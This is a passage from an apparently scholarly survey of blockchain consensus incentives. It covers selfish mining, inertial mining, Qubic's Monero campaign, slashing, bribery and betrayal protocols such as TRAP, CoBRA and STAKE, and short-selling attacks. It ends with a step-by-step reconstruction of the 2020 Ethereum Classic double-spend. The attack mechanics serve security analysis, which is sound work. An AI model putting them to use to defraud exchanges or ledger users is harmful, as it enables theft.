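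Under the better strategies, a miner sometimes keeps working on a branch that has fallen behind. When γ = 0, a miner with 35 per cent of the power and one secret block should continue even after the others have found two, and give up when they find a third. This weakens the case for random tie-breaking. A miner who catches up from behind can publish its branch late and still get half the others to mine on it, so the threshold under Eyal and Sirer's proposal is about 23.2 per cent, not 25.

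Selfish mining can also make double-spending attempts free. Nakamoto calculates that if an attacker has 35 per cent of the mining power, a merchant who waits for 41 blocks has less than a 0.1 per cent chance of losing the payment. But Sapirshtein and colleagues point out that a miner who already profits from withholding blocks can put a conflicting payment in its secret blocks every time. A failed attempt costs it nothing extra, so it can keep trying until one succeeds.

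These thresholds assume that blocks reach everyone before anyone finds the next one. With delays, Sapirshtein and colleagues prove that even the smallest miner can gain by deviating occasionally. Suppose a natural fork leaves a miner with a branch of nine of its own blocks against ten public ones. If it follows the rules, it gives up all nine. Its chance of catching up may be low, but it doesn't fall as the fork gets longer, while the number of blocks it could save rises. If the fork is long enough, the miner does better to keep mining on its own branch. Sapirshtein and colleagues don't calculate the size of this gain, but it would be tiny for a miner with 1 per cent of the power, which would almost never have nine blocks in such a fork.

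Kiayias, Koutsoupias and colleagues (2016) proved in *Blockchain Mining Games* that mining by the rules is an equilibrium when every miner is small enough. If miners must publish every block immediately and can choose only where to mine, the rules are an equilibrium as long as no miner has more than 36.1 per cent of the mining power, and a miner with more than 45.5 per cent will always deviate. If miners can withhold blocks but must announce that they have found them, the rules are an equilibrium up to at least 30.8 per cent. Real miners can also keep a discovery secret, so even this second game is easier to analyse than Bitcoin.

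### Inertial mining

A different rule for choosing between branches might remove these limits. Mueller-Frank, Pan and Tamuz (2026) propose one called inertial mining in *Decentralized Equilibrium for Bitcoin Mining*. Miners publish every block immediately and extend the single public chain, as they do now. If a competing branch appears, they switch to it only if it is at least *I* blocks longer than the branch they were already extending. If the block they are working on gains two successors simultaneously, they choose between them at random. As long as everyone complies, no competing branch appears, so the result is the same as under Bitcoin's present rules.

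Suppose I is 6 and a pool with 30 per cent of the power has two secret blocks. The other miners find one block, and the pool publishes its branch. Under the current rules, everyone would switch to it. Under inertial mining, the others keep mining on their own branch, and the pool must increase its lead from one to six before they switch. The chance that a miner with share α ever gains k blocks on the others is (α/(1 − α))^k, so the pool succeeds with probability (3/7)⁵, or about 1.4 per cent. Otherwise the others eventually overtake it, and it loses both blocks.

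Mueller-Frank and colleagues define each miner's payoff as its long-run share of the longest chain. They prove that if every miner has less than half of the mining power, inertial mining is a Nash equilibrium for a large enough I. The theorem covers every possible deviation.

The proof keeps accounts for a single deviator. It calls one of the deviator's blocks dishonest if the deviator withholds it or builds it anywhere other than where the others are mining. Honest blocks never have the same height, so whenever an honest block drops out of the final chain, a dishonest one has taken its place. The proof charges the loss to that dishonest block or, late in a long run of dishonest blocks, to the first block of the run. Each of the deviator's blocks then gets a score:

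$$(1-\alpha)\cdot[\text{1 if it stays on the chain}]+\alpha\cdot[\text{number of honest blocks charged to it}].$$

With these weights, the deviator's share exceeds α only if its blocks score more than 1 − α on average. An honest block never scores more than that. A dishonest block that survives and replaces one honest block scores 1, but it may well not survive:

- With probability α, the deviator also finds the next block. The others may then accept its branch without a contest, but the block has replaced nothing and scores 1 − α.
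- Otherwise the block faces a rival of the same height, and the random choice gives it at most an even chance.

Its average score is therefore at most α(1 − α) + (1 − α)/2, apart from rare long runs. For α = 0.3 this is 0.56, which is 0.14 less than the score of an honest block that stays on the chain (0.7). Long runs can replace many honest blocks or get I blocks ahead, but if I is large enough, they add less than this difference.

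That difference shrinks to nothing as α approaches one half, so the value of I must grow. Mueller-Frank and colleagues haven't calculated how large it must be, but they expect a practical number unless some miner has extremely close to half the power. The formula for gaining k blocks gives an idea of the scale. To keep a miner's chance of ever gaining k blocks below 1 per cent, k must be at least 6 for a miner with 30 per cent of the power, 23 for one with 45 per cent and 116 for one with 49 per cent.

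Inertial mining doesn't remove bad equilibria. If every miner extends only its own blocks, the largest miner's chain becomes the longest and earns all the rewards, even if that miner has only 30 per cent of the mining power. No other miner can gain by deviating, because the rest would ignore its blocks. Mueller-Frank and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since the other miners would leave and bitcoin would probably lose its value. But they prove that a miner with more than half of the mining power earns essentially all the blocks in every equilibrium.

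### Carrying out the punishment

Inertial mining deters a deviator only if the other miners will work on a branch that is shorter than the longest public one. Their blocks earn nothing unless that branch overtakes the longer one. In the example with I = 6, these miners have 70 per cent of the power and are one block behind, so they take the lead after about five more blocks on average. A miner that expects the others to stay on the shorter branch has good reason to stay too, because they would ignore a block it added to the pool's branch.

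But this depends on what miners expect of one another. If miners with more than 20 of those 70 percentage points switch to the longer branch, perhaps because they still run the old software, the pool's side has most of the power, and the miners who stayed will probably lose their blocks. The theorem assumes that everyone except the deviator has adopted the rule, so it doesn't show that adopting it early is profitable. It also doesn't show that staying on the shorter branch is a miner's best choice once a fork exists, since a Nash equilibrium doesn't require this.

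Miners also need to know which branch the others were extending. Under the present rules, a node that has been offline can find the right chain by choosing the one with the most work. With inertial mining, the longest chain may be the deviator's, and the node can't determine this from the blocks alone.

An accidental split causes similar trouble. Suppose a network failure divides the miners into two equal halves, and they reconnect with branches of the same length. Each half stays on its own branch until one is I blocks ahead, which takes I² blocks on average. When I is 6, that is 36 blocks, or six hours. When I is 23, it is nearly four days. Mueller-Frank and colleagues leave network failures out of their model. They suggest settling forks of a single block at random, which would deal with most such failures, and believe their proof would still work.

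### Qubic's campaign on Monero

In August 2025 Qubic, a blockchain project that directs its members' computers to outside tasks, had them mine Monero, a privacy-focused cryptocurrency. It announced a "51% takeover" and a demonstration of selfish mining. In *Inside Qubic's Selfish Mining Campaign on Monero*, Lee and Kim (2025) reconstructed the campaign up to mid-October. Because Monero blocks don't reveal who mined them, Lee and Kim combined records from Monero nodes, data that Monero users had collected from Qubic's network, and keys that Qubic later disclosed.

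Qubic found 23.4 per cent of the observed blocks. Its share went above 50 per cent for a few short intervals but never reached 51 per cent over a whole day. Miners found 58,944 blocks, of which 55,937 stayed on the main chain. The orphans were 1,227 blocks from Qubic and 1,780 from other miners, some of which were probably lost in ordinary forks. Qubic lost 9 per cent of its blocks, while other miners lost 4 per cent of theirs.

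Lee and Kim identified ten periods in which Qubic seemed to be withholding blocks. Its share of the mining power averaged 28.3 per cent in these periods, and γ was close to zero because its blocks reached other nodes late. Eyal and Sirer's formula predicts that such a miner will get 24.6 per cent of the blocks on the main chain. Qubic got 25.8 per cent, more than predicted but less than it would have earned by following the rules.

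In five of the ten periods, Qubic had more than a third of the mining power, so the formula predicts a gain, but its share of the main chain exceeded its share of the power in only two of them. In the period when it had the most power, 38 per cent, the formula predicts 44 per cent of the chain, but Qubic got 28 per cent. It lost all 14 ties that Lee and Kim could assess. Several times, its miners also found two blocks on top of the same block, and at most one of the two could count.

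Monero adjusts its difficulty much faster than Bitcoin, so Qubic didn't have to wait weeks for the difficulty to fall. Lee and Kim estimate that Qubic earned about 462 extra blocks from the lower difficulty between the ten periods. Even so, it ended with 11,045 blocks over the ten periods and the intervals after them, about 460 fewer than the roughly 11,505 it would have earned by following the rules.

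Qubic had other reasons to mine. It reported selling the Monero it earned to buy back its own token, QUBIC, and to pay its miners bonuses, and the campaign brought it publicity. Any outside benefit worth more than 460 blocks would have made up for the shortfall. Kroll, Davey and Felten call an attack with outside motives a Goldfinger attack, and Lee and Kim consider whether Qubic could have gained by damaging confidence in Monero. The prices don't show a lasting benefit. Between 1 August and 17 October, Monero fell by 1 per cent and QUBIC by 43 per cent. Lee and Kim caution that prices alone can't show whether Qubic benefited, since the publicity may have had separate value.

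Qubic also had trouble keeping its blocks secret. Monero users monitored its network, reconstructed some hidden blocks and tried to publish them before Qubic did. Qubic responded by encrypting its messages and leaving transactions out of the data it sent to its miners. Eyal and Sirer had considered leaking hidden blocks as a defence in 2013 but thought that a pool could find and expel the members responsible.

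### Why selfish mining has been rare

Mueller-Frank and colleagues report that observers have seen little selfish mining on Bitcoin in more than sixteen years. They cite statistical evidence of it on other ledgers, strongest for Monacoin and Bitcoin Cash.

Large-scale withholding would be easy to detect. Eyal and Sirer cite a rate of about one accidental fork every 60 blocks, while a selfish pool with 35 per cent of the mining power and γ = 0 would orphan about a quarter of all blocks. The pool could hide its identity by changing addresses, but the orphans would still be visible. Occasional withholding by a smaller miner would be much harder to detect.

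A lack of large pools can't fully explain it either. In 2013 Eyal and Sirer noted that some pools had more than a quarter of Bitcoin's mining power, and at times more than a third. According to *Exploring the Attack Surface of Blockchain* (2019), the pool GHash.IO held over 51 per cent for a day in July 2014. Sapirshtein and colleagues suggest that some pools may have been too poorly connected to profit. For a well-connected pool, the months of waiting and the risk to bitcoin's price may have outweighed a gain of a few per cent. Its members could also have left for another pool if they disapproved.

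The rarity of selfish mining is therefore weak evidence that Bitcoin's rules are an equilibrium. When every miner is below the threshold, the theory predicts that selfish mining will be rare. If a pool above the threshold still complies, it either is not rational in the model's sense or has a payoff the model leaves out, such as the future value of its coins and equipment. That payoff might make compliance an equilibrium, but it can change. A pool that plans to stop mining, or that earns its money elsewhere as Qubic did, has less reason to protect the value of the coin it mines.

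## Deposits, penalties and bribes in proof-of-stake protocols

In a proof-of-stake ledger, validators lock up coins as a deposit and sign their votes, so the protocol can confiscate the deposit of anyone who signs contradictory votes. Bitcoin's rules can't fine a miner in this way, because the miner's machines are outside the ledger. Whether the threat of losing a deposit deters cheating depends on how many validators must cheat for an attack to succeed, whether the penalty arrives in time, and how much they can steal.

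### The price of a double signature

When 3f + 1 validators vote and a block needs a certificate of 2f + 1 signatures, any two certificates share at least f + 1 signers. If more than f validators deviate, conflicting blocks can both get certificates, but anyone who holds the two certificates can use them to identify at least f + 1 validators who signed both blocks, and the protocol can slash their deposits.

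Suppose there are 100 validators, f is 33 and each deposit is 32 coins. A block needs 67 signatures, so a fork (two conflicting blocks with certificates) requires 34 validators to sign both. If all 34 are rational, a briber must offer them more in total than the 34 × 32 = 1,088 coins they risk.

Suppose that 33 validators are malicious and willing to lose their deposits. The attacker delays messages so that the 66 validators that sign only once split into two groups of 33 that can't receive each other's messages. Each group needs 34 more signatures. The malicious validators supply 33 of them to both groups, so only one rational validator has to sign twice, and bribing it with slightly more than 32 coins is enough to break safety.

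| Malicious validators | Rational double signers needed | Total bribe must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 34 | 1,088 |
| 10 | 24 | 768 |
| 20 | 14 | 448 |
| 33 | 1 | 32 |

The double signers lose 1,088 coins in every row, but the bribe falls to one thirty-fourth of that sum. If k rational validators share a gain G, which includes any bribes, and the protocol manages to collect a deposit D with probability π, slashing deters them when

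$$\frac{G}{k}\le \pi D.$$

If the protocol collects only half the time, a bribe of just over 16 coins is enough in the last row.

For a single decision, a designer may be able to put a limit on G. *CoBRA* (Avarikioti, Kokoris Kogias and colleagues, 2025) shows that a ledger that keeps running has no such natural limit. Suppose a network failure divides the ledger's users into two groups, and a coalition has 500 spare coins. It spends the same 500 coins in both groups and so gets 500 coins' worth of goods for free, which is less than the 1,088 coins it stands to lose. But validators also earn fees on both branches of the ledger. Once the coalition has earned its 500 coins back, it can spend them twice again, and after three rounds the free goods are worth 1,500 coins, more than it stands to lose. The gain could also exceed the loss if the coalition started with more spare coins or received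 money from dishonest customers.

### Punishing only the attacker

In *The Economic Limits of Permissionless Consensus*, Budish, Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden (2024) ask when a protocol can make attackers lose money without harming anyone else. Nakamoto relied on a fall in bitcoin's price to deter attacks, but that fall would hurt everyone who owns bitcoin. A more recent idea is for Bitcoin's users to respond to an attack by changing the mining puzzle, but this would make honest miners' specialised machines worthless along with the attacker's.

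Budish and colleagues call a protocol "expensive to attack in the absence of collapse" if anyone who causes a fork suffers a loss that honest participants don't share. Whether this is possible depends on the network and on whether honest participants stay online:

| Message delays | Honest participants | Impossible once the attacker controls |
|---|---|---|
| Known limit | May go offline | one half |
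| No known limit | Always online | one third |
| Known limit | Always online | two thirds |

In the first two rows, an attacker large enough to cause a fork can also escape targeted punishment. Suppose honest participants may go offline, and two groups, X and Y, control equal resources. The protocol has to keep working if either group disappears. X can therefore ignore Y, build its own history in secret and publish it later. Someone who joins afterwards can't tell which group was honest, so a rule that punished X would also punish X if X were honest and Y were the attacker. This rules out targeted punishment in Bitcoin and in longest-chain proof-of-stake protocols.

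If messages may take arbitrarily long, a malicious group Y can deceive two honest groups of the same size, X and Z, by talking to both while they can't hear each other. The protocol must let X and Y continue without Z, and Y and Z continue without X, so X and Z accept conflicting payments. Y can sell all its coins before they discover the conflict, so even a collapse in the coin's price wouldn't hurt it.

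Budish and colleagues construct a protocol that works against any attacker with less than two thirds of the stake, assuming a known limit on delays and honest participants who stay online. Conflicting votes identify the culprits, deposits stay locked until the evidence has reached everyone, and the honest participants then agree on whom to slash. The protocol uses one time limit for normal operation, which may be a few seconds, and another, Δ\*, for attacks. Δ\* is the time people need to get a message through by any available means during an attack, and may be days or weeks. Budish and colleagues think this justifies Ethereum's long wait before validators can withdraw their deposits.

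An expensive attack can still be profitable. An attacker that controls 34 of the 100 validators loses 1,088 coins but makes a profit if it steals 2,000, or if it has bet enough on a fall in the coin's price. A designer therefore also has to limit what the attacker can steal, or give one of the conspirators a reason to stop the attack.

### TRAP: a reward for betrayal

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli (2021), in *TRAP*, pay conspirators to expose their own coalition. Their protocol makes one decision and needs no known limit on message delays. They assume that a disagreement is worth at most G to the coalition, and that its malicious members leave all of this to the k rational ones. With 100 validators, it works as follows:

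1. The validators run a consensus protocol that produces evidence against double signers, but they treat its result as provisional.
2. Each validator broadcasts an encrypted message, which normally contains a fingerprint of the provisional result. A conspirator that wants to betray the others sends their double signatures instead.
3. Each validator broadcasts a list of the first 67 encrypted messages it received, and then the key to its own.
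4. If 67 messages contain the same result, that result is final. If a message contains valid evidence, the validators pick one betrayer at random for the reward, slash the other double signers and settle on a single result.

The encryption protects the betrayers. Without it, malicious conspirators could threaten to claim the reward themselves as soon as they saw anyone else do so. In TRAP, a claim counts only if it appears on at least 34 lists, and by the time the keys are revealed, it is too late to add a new claim.

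Suppose 20 validators are malicious, 26 are rational and 54 are honest. The coalition splits the honest validators into two groups of 27. With its own 46 signatures, each group has 73, six more than it needs, so seven betrayers can stop both branches. If the disagreement is worth 1,000 coins, loyalty to the coalition pays each rational member 1,000/26, or about 38.5. The reward for betrayal is 33 deposits. If seven members betray, each has a one-in-seven chance of winning the reward and otherwise loses its own deposit L. Betrayal is better if

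$$\frac{33L-6L}{7}>38.5,$$

so a deposit of 10 coins is just enough. Fines from the other conspirators cover the reward. Rational validators therefore can't make money by staging a conspiracy and then exposing it.

Ranchal-Pedrosa and Gramoli prove that TRAP is (k,t)-robust, except for a tiny chance that someone breaks the cryptography, if n is greater than both 3k/2 + 3t and 2(k + t). The second condition requires an honest majority, which means at least 51 of the 100 validators. The first excludes the case in which 33 malicious validators bribe a single rational one, because 3/2 + 99 is 100.5, which is more than 100. It also excludes their own illustrative example of seven generals, two of them traitors and one open to bribes, because 3/2 + 6 is 7.5, which is more than 7.

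TRAP's deposits also depend on G. On a continuing ledger, the coalition can keep increasing G while the network is divided, and its members can punish a betrayer in later rounds, as in the repeated conspiracy that Srivastava and Gujar describe.

### CoBRA: a limit on what becomes final

CoBRA is designed for a continuing ledger and limits how much money the coalition can spend twice. Avarikioti and colleagues first prove what protocols based on certificates can't do for "silent" clients, who accept a payment on the strength of a certificate without asking anyone else. Applied to 100 validators, their results are:

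- If messages may take arbitrarily long, 33 Byzantine validators and one rational one are enough to defeat any such protocol. The double signers can withdraw their deposits before the honest validators discover the fork, so even the price of 32 coins disappears.
- With 20 Byzantine and 14 rational validators, certificates of 67 signatures are still insecure unless something limits the coalition's spare coins and rewards. Paying betrayers doesn't help, because the fork can be worth more than any reward.
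- If messages always arrive within Δ\*, the limit rises, but no such protocol is secure once 67 validators are Byzantine or rational. They can produce as many certificates as they like without any honest signature.
- Even below that limit, the protocol can't finalise unlimited sums before Δ\* has passed.

Larger certificates can help when there are few Byzantine validators. If 20 of 100 validators are Byzantine and a certificate takes 80 signatures, any two certificates share at least 60 signers. With 39 rational validators, only 59 aren't honest, so at least one honest validator would have to sign both certificates. But if the Byzantine validators refuse to sign, everyone else has to, so the ledger stops if even one rational validator doesn't sign.

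CoBRA still requires 67 signatures for a certificate and assumes that messages arrive within Δ\*. Up to 33 validators may be Byzantine, and at most 66 may be Byzantine or rational, which leaves at least 34 honest ones. An honest validator finalises a block once it is Δ\* old, provided that no conflicting block has appeared. It also finalises transactions in newer blocks, up to a total value of one deposit. A client accepts a payment when 67 validators have voted that it is final.

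In the worst case there are 33 Byzantine and 33 rational validators. Every branch needs the signature of at least one of the 34 honest validators, so a coalition of the other 66 can create at most 34 branches, each with up to 32 coins of recent payments. One branch would have existed anyway, so the coalition gains at most 33 × 32 = 1,056 coins, or 32 for each rational validator if the Byzantine ones take nothing. This equals the deposit that each would lose, so rational validators comply only because the model assumes that validators comply when indifferent. The rule leaves no margin for a bribe from outside the ledger, and Avarikioti and colleagues treat validators who respond to such bribes as Byzantine.

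Deposits must stay locked for more than 2Δ\*. An honest validator may finalise a block at time t, and the coalition may get another honest validator to sign a conflicting block just before t + Δ\*. News of that conflicting block may take another Δ\* to reach the first validator.

A limit of 32 coins per period would be impractical on a busy ledger, so CoBRA raises it when more validators sign. Some of the extra signatures come from honest validators, who won't also sign other branches.

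| Validators that signed recent blocks | Coins final before Δ\* passes |
|---|---|
| 67 to 75 | 32 |
| 76 | 44 |
| 80 | 53 |
| 84 | 66 |
| 85 or more | no limit |

With 85 signers, at least 19 of the 34 honest validators are on the same branch, so no other branch can reach 85.

Avarikioti and colleagues examined a million consecutive blocks on Cosmos and found that over 99 per cent had more than the five-sixths participation needed to remove the limit. The longest spell of low participation lasted 147 blocks, or about 15 minutes. Cosmos handles about $180,000 in that time on average, less than the smallest active validator's deposit of about $470,000. The limit would therefore rarely have delayed a payment, although it could do so if a spell of low participation coincided with trading at three times the average rate.

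Pricing transactions is harder on ledgers that carry more than one kind of asset. CoBRA needs a value for each block, and a digital artwork or a little-traded token is hard to value. Avarikioti and colleagues suggest that the payer state a value. A recipient who disagrees can wait 2Δ\* instead.

If between 34 and 66 validators are Byzantine, CoBRA can't prevent forks, but it can compensate the victims. The victims lose at most 1,056 coins, and the fork exposes at least 34 double signers, whose deposits total at least 1,088 coins.

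### STAKE: betting on the network

*STAKE* (Naderi and Gramoli, 2026) also needs only 34 honest validators out of 100 and allows up to 33 Byzantine ones, but it doesn't assume a known limit on delays. It extends TRAP's idea to a continuing ledger. The protocol divides the fines equally among the betrayers, returns their deposits and temporarily keeps them off the committee. With 33 Byzantine and 33 rational validators, 17 betrayers are enough to alert everyone to a two-branch attack.

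CoBRA's impossibility results seem to exclude such a protocol. STAKE avoids them with two further assumptions. Each validator must deposit a fixed fraction of what it could spend, and attempts to isolate honest validators from one another usually fail. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p and a double spend takes two successes, both succeed with probability p². When Byzantine validators can use their gains as bribes, Naderi and Gramoli's condition for a validator with deposit s and spendable coins ℓ is

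$$\frac{s}{\ell}>p^2.$$

If p is 0.1, a validator that can spend $1,000 has to deposit just over $10. If p is 0.001, a deposit of $1,000 is enough for a validator that can spend $1 billion. If there were no bribes and as many rational validators as Byzantine ones, deposits half as large would be enough.

Raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the necessary deposit from 1 to 25 per cent of what the validator can spend. In the worst-case model behind CoBRA's impossibility results, the attacker decides when messages arrive, so isolation always works and p is 1. Avarikioti and colleagues had left for later work the case of networks that fail only with some probability, so the two papers don't contradict each other. As evidence that p is small, Naderi and Gramoli say they know of no successful double spend on Bitcoin since 2013. But Bitcoin has no fixed committee whose members could conspire to isolate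 the rest, so its record is weak evidence of how often such a conspiracy would succeed.

The deposit also has to reflect everything a validator can spend. Naderi and Gramoli consider regulated ledgers that check who their validators are, but they also assume that other participants can't tell whether two accounts have the same owner. If a validator declares $1,000 and deposits $10, but has another $100,000 under a different name, it has deposited about 0.01 per cent of its money rather than 1 per cent.

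### A ledger with no honest validators

In *Playing the SMR Game with Existential Honesty*, Avarikioti and colleagues don't require any validator to be honest. Of 100 validators, 33 may be Byzantine and the other 67 open to bribes. CoBRA's results show that clients can't be safe in this situation without communicating, so they have to communicate. Messages arrive within a known time Δ, and full nodes store certificates for the clients. At least one full node must be honest, always online and reachable by every client, but nobody needs to know which one.

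A client follows four rules:

1. When it comes online, it asks the full nodes for all the certificates they have stored.
2. It forwards every certificate it receives to the full nodes.
3. It waits 2Δ before accepting a payment.
4. If it has seen two conflicting histories by then, it accepts neither, nor anything built on them.

The wait gives a certificate time to reach the honest full node and then every online client. Suppose one client accepts a payment at noon. It forwarded the certificates at least 2Δ earlier, so any client about to accept a conflicting payment at noon or later has already received them and stops. Validators therefore can't profit from double spending, whatever they sign. Safety in this design follows from the clients' behaviour and doesn't depend on incentives.

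Incentives still matter for liveness, because a client that has seen a fork stops for good. In the 100-validator example, a fork takes 34 double signers, so 33 Byzantine validators have to bribe one rational one. If a block carries at most 1 coin in fees, the bribe must exceed 32 − 1/67, or about 31.99 coins. By paying this bribe and losing its own 33 deposits, the attacker can halt the ledger permanently. Avarikioti and colleagues offer no way to restart it without an honest majority.

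Avarikioti and colleagues prove that no client ever stops if the attacker's reserves are at most 31 coins. But they count a bribe as coming from reserves only to the extent that it exceeds the attacker's income from the block it concerns. This is sensible for attacks that have to continue block after block, but a fork only has to succeed once, and an attacker that earns 33/67 of a coin per block can save 32 coins in about 65 blocks. They acknowledge that an attacker could pay for a fork this way.

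If the committee changes, clients mustn't stay offline for too long. Former validators that have withdrawn their deposits can no longer lose them, so they would sign an alternative history for any positive bribe. Suppose deposits remain slashable for ten periods after the one in which a committee served. A client whose last accepted block is from period 100 keeps the full guarantees if it returns by period 110. If it returns later, it may find two plausible histories and be unable to choose. The honest full node can't help, because the client can't distinguish it from one that the attacker runs. Safety still holds, but the client may never accept another payment.

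For 100 validators, the four designs compare as follows:

| | Most Byzantine | Most Byzantine and rational together | Honest parties needed | Message delays | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 32, if any are rational | 49 | 51 validators | no known limit | one decision with a capped gain |
| CoBRA | 33 | 66 | 34 validators | known limit | a continuing ledger |
| STAKE | 33 | 66 | 34 validators | no known limit, but isolation rarely works | a continuing ledger, if deposits match what validators can spend |
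| Existential honesty | 33 | 100 | one full node | known limit | clients who wait and share certificates |

### Paying validators to leave a transaction out

An attacker can also bribe validators to censor a transaction, which leaves no contradictory signatures to punish. The attacker and validators don't need to trust each other, because a program on the ledger can handle the payment. *CoBRA*, by Avarikioti and colleagues, describes one that pays validators in the next block if the victim's balance hasn't changed.

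As a defence, CoBRA pays out fees only for periods in which at least 67 different validators have had a block accepted. Since at most 66 are Byzantine or rational, at least one of these blocks came from an honest validator, who would have included the victim's transaction. A coalition that keeps every honest block out earns no fees, and the attacker eventually runs out of money for bribes. The attacker can still delay a transaction, and a validator that accepts a bribe larger than the fee earns more than one that complies, so full compliance is not an equilibrium. CoBRA guarantees only that rational validators gain nothing by helping to cause a fork or to censor a transaction permanently.

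Without honest validators, an attacker can censor transactions indefinitely and pay for it out of its share of the fees. The existential-honesty protocol divides a block's fees equally among the 67 validators in its certificate. Let ρ be the attacker's share of these signatures, V the fees on all pending transactions and c the fees on those it wants to leave out. The rational signers together lose (1 − ρ)c, so the attacker must pay them slightly more than that. It earns ρ(V − c) from the block. Its income covers the bribes if

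$$(1-\rho)\,c<\rho\,(V-c)\iff c<\rho V.$$

Avarikioti and colleagues prove that this is the exact limit if the rational signers all know of the same transactions, and that the attacker must pay for anything beyond it from its reserves. With 33 of the 67 signatures, ρ is about 0.49. If pending fees total 100 coins, the attacker can leave out transactions whose fees total up to about 49 coins in every block. Censoring 50 coins' worth would cost it 0.75 coins from its reserves per block. With only 10 signatures, its income would cover about 15 coins' worth.

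This limit gives individual users little protection. To guarantee inclusion against an attacker with 33 signatures and no reserves, a transaction must offer a fee of at least 33/34 of the combined fees on all other pending transactions. If those fees total 100 coins, it must offer about 97. The attacker can exclude an ordinary payment with a fee of 0.1 coins indefinitely, because doing so reduces its income by about 0.1 coins per block, half in bribes and half in lost fees.

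A user who can pay more than the threshold will eventually get their transaction included. If the fee always exceeds the threshold by at least δ, an attacker with reserves B can keep the transaction out of at most 2B/δ blocks, or 60 blocks if B is 30 and δ is 1. These results assume that a block can hold any number of transactions. Avarikioti and colleagues leave open whether the bound on censorship still holds when blocks have a size limit, as real blocks do.

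## Profits made outside the protocol

An attacker that permanently halts Avarikioti and colleagues' ledger without honest validators loses about 1,088 coins, made up of its own 33 deposits and a bribe for one more validator. It gains nothing on the ledger itself, but it may gain elsewhere by short selling. Suppose it borrows 5,440 coins and sells them before the attack, which lowers the price by 20 per cent. The attacker then buys the coins back and returns them, gaining the equivalent of 1,088 coins at the old price. This covers the whole loss, and a larger short position or a steeper fall would make the attack profitable.

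### Ford and Böhme's argument

Ford and Böhme (2019), in *Rationality is Self-Defeating in Permissionless Systems*, argue that an open system that relies on rational participants gives somebody a rational motive to break it. They make three assumptions:

1. Anyone can join the system under an anonymous identity, so the police and courts can't be relied on to find an attacker.
2. The system doesn't dominate the world economy. Outsiders can raise, at least temporarily, as much money as the whole system is worth.
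3. The system really depends on its assumption about behaviour. Its designers assume that participants won't do a certain thing, and doing it would noticeably raise the chance of a visible failure.

Without the third assumption, the system would be secure against Byzantine participants anyway, and its designers wouldn't need to assume rationality.

The attacker proceeds in four steps:

1. It finds a behaviour that the designers ruled out because it loses money, such as signing two conflicting blocks.
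2. It joins the system, buys whatever stake it needs, and gradually builds a short position on an outside market that will survive the failure.
3. It carries out the behaviour, and people who trusted the system see it fail.
4. It buys the coins back at the lower price and keeps the profit.

The attacker looks Byzantine only to an analyst who leaves the short position out of its payoff.

The attack doesn't have to work every time. The attacker has an advantage over other traders because it alone knows when a failure is about to become more likely. Ford and Böhme add that even a failed attack may lower the price a little, once people learn the system was weaker than they thought.

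### When the bet pays for the attack

Suppose an attack costs 10 million in lost deposits whether or not it works, and success lowers the coin's price by 20 per cent. A short position of 100 million then gains 20 million. If the attack succeeds with probability q, the expected profit in millions is 20q − 10, so the attacker breaks even at q = 1/2. For a cost C, a price fall d and a short position S, the attack pays if

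$$q>\frac{C}{dS}.$$

With a position of 500 million, the attacker breaks even at a 10 per cent chance of success, but with 50 million it breaks even only if success is certain. The table starts from the position of 100 million and changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Break-even chance of success |
|---|---|
| As above | 50% |
| A failed attack also lowers the price, by 2% | 44% |
| Holding the position costs 0.03% a day for 30 days | 55% |
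| One time in four, the exchange closes the position before the attack and keeps 10 million in collateral | 67% |
| Opening and closing the position moves the price, which costs 6 million | 80% |
| Exchanges detect the attack and pay only 60% of the winnings | 83% |
| The market can absorb a position of only 40 million | impossible |

The fourth row describes a risk for anyone who sells short with borrowed money, because the exchange closes the position if the price rises too far. The attacker can then call off the attack and keep its deposits, but it has lost its collateral. Several of these conditions together can rule out an attack that would be possible under any one of them. If trading costs 6 million and exchanges pay only 60 per cent, the attacker spends 16 million to gain at most 12 million.

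An attacker may also own coins or mining machines that lose value. If it owns 50 million worth, a 20 per cent fall costs it another 10 million, and half of its short position only offsets that loss.

The size of the fall is hard to predict. *The Hidden Plumbing of Stablecoins* (2026) lists a fall of about 30 per cent in Ethereum's coin within hours of the DAO theft in 2016, and of 20 to 22 per cent in the Ronin network's coin after a theft in 2022. But the thieves exploited services connected to a ledger, not its consensus protocol. Prices have reacted less consistently to double-spending. According to *Double-Spend Counterattacks* (2020), Bitcoin Gold fell after an attack in 2018, Litecoin Cash stayed about level after one in 2019, and Bitcoin Gold rose after another in 2020, when a short seller would have lost money.

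### Goldfinger attacks

Kroll and colleagues named the Goldfinger attack after a film villain who tries to make the US gold reserve radioactive so that his own gold gains value. They suggested three possible attackers: a government that wants to stop illegal payments, a protest movement, and an investor with a short position. In 2013 they thought that nobody could build a large enough short position in bitcoin, so they considered governments the most likely attackers.

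One model treats an attempt to destroy a cryptocurrency as a game. The currency's owners first set a mining reward, and miners spend that amount on mining. An attacker can then destroy the currency by spending more than the miners. The reward deters the attacker only if it is at least as large as the attacker's gain from destroying the currency.

The owners may not know how large that gain is. Suppose the currency is worth 1,000 to them, and the attacker's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 800. A reward of 800 would deter every attacker but leave the owners only 200. They do best with a reward of 500, which leaves them 500 if the currency survives, or 312.5 on average. They therefore accept a 37.5 per cent chance of losing the currency. Kroll and colleagues point out that an attacker might not have to attack, because a credible threat could frighten people into abandoning the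 currency.

A collapse in the coin's price can deter some attackers and reward others. Budish (2018), in *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain*, finds that a ledger is cheaper to secure if an attack destroys the coin's value and miners can't use their machines for anything else, because the attacker then loses what its machines were worth. But an attacker would profit from the collapse if its short position were larger than its investment in coins and machines. If the price doesn't collapse, short selling isn't profitable, but the attacker's machines keep their value and it can sell any coins it has stolen.

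### Rented mining power on Ethereum Classic

On a small ledger, an attacker can rent a majority of the mining power and cheat an exchange. Bitquery's *Attacker Stole 807K ETC in Ethereum Classic 51% Attack* reconstructs the first of the three attacks on Ethereum Classic in the summer of 2020. It compares the public chain with the one the attacker built in secret:

1. Between 29 and 31 July, the attacker withdrew 807,260 coins, worth $5.6 million, from an exchange.
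2. On 31 July, it rented mining power at twice the usual price and began mining in secret.
3. In its hidden blocks, it moved the coins to other wallets that it controlled.
4. On the public chain, it sent the same coins back to the exchange in small amounts. The exchange credited the deposits, which gave the attacker hours to sell them for dollars or bitcoin and withdraw the money.
5. After about 12 hours, it published the hidden blocks. Its chain replaced some 3,600 public blocks, and the deposits disappeared.

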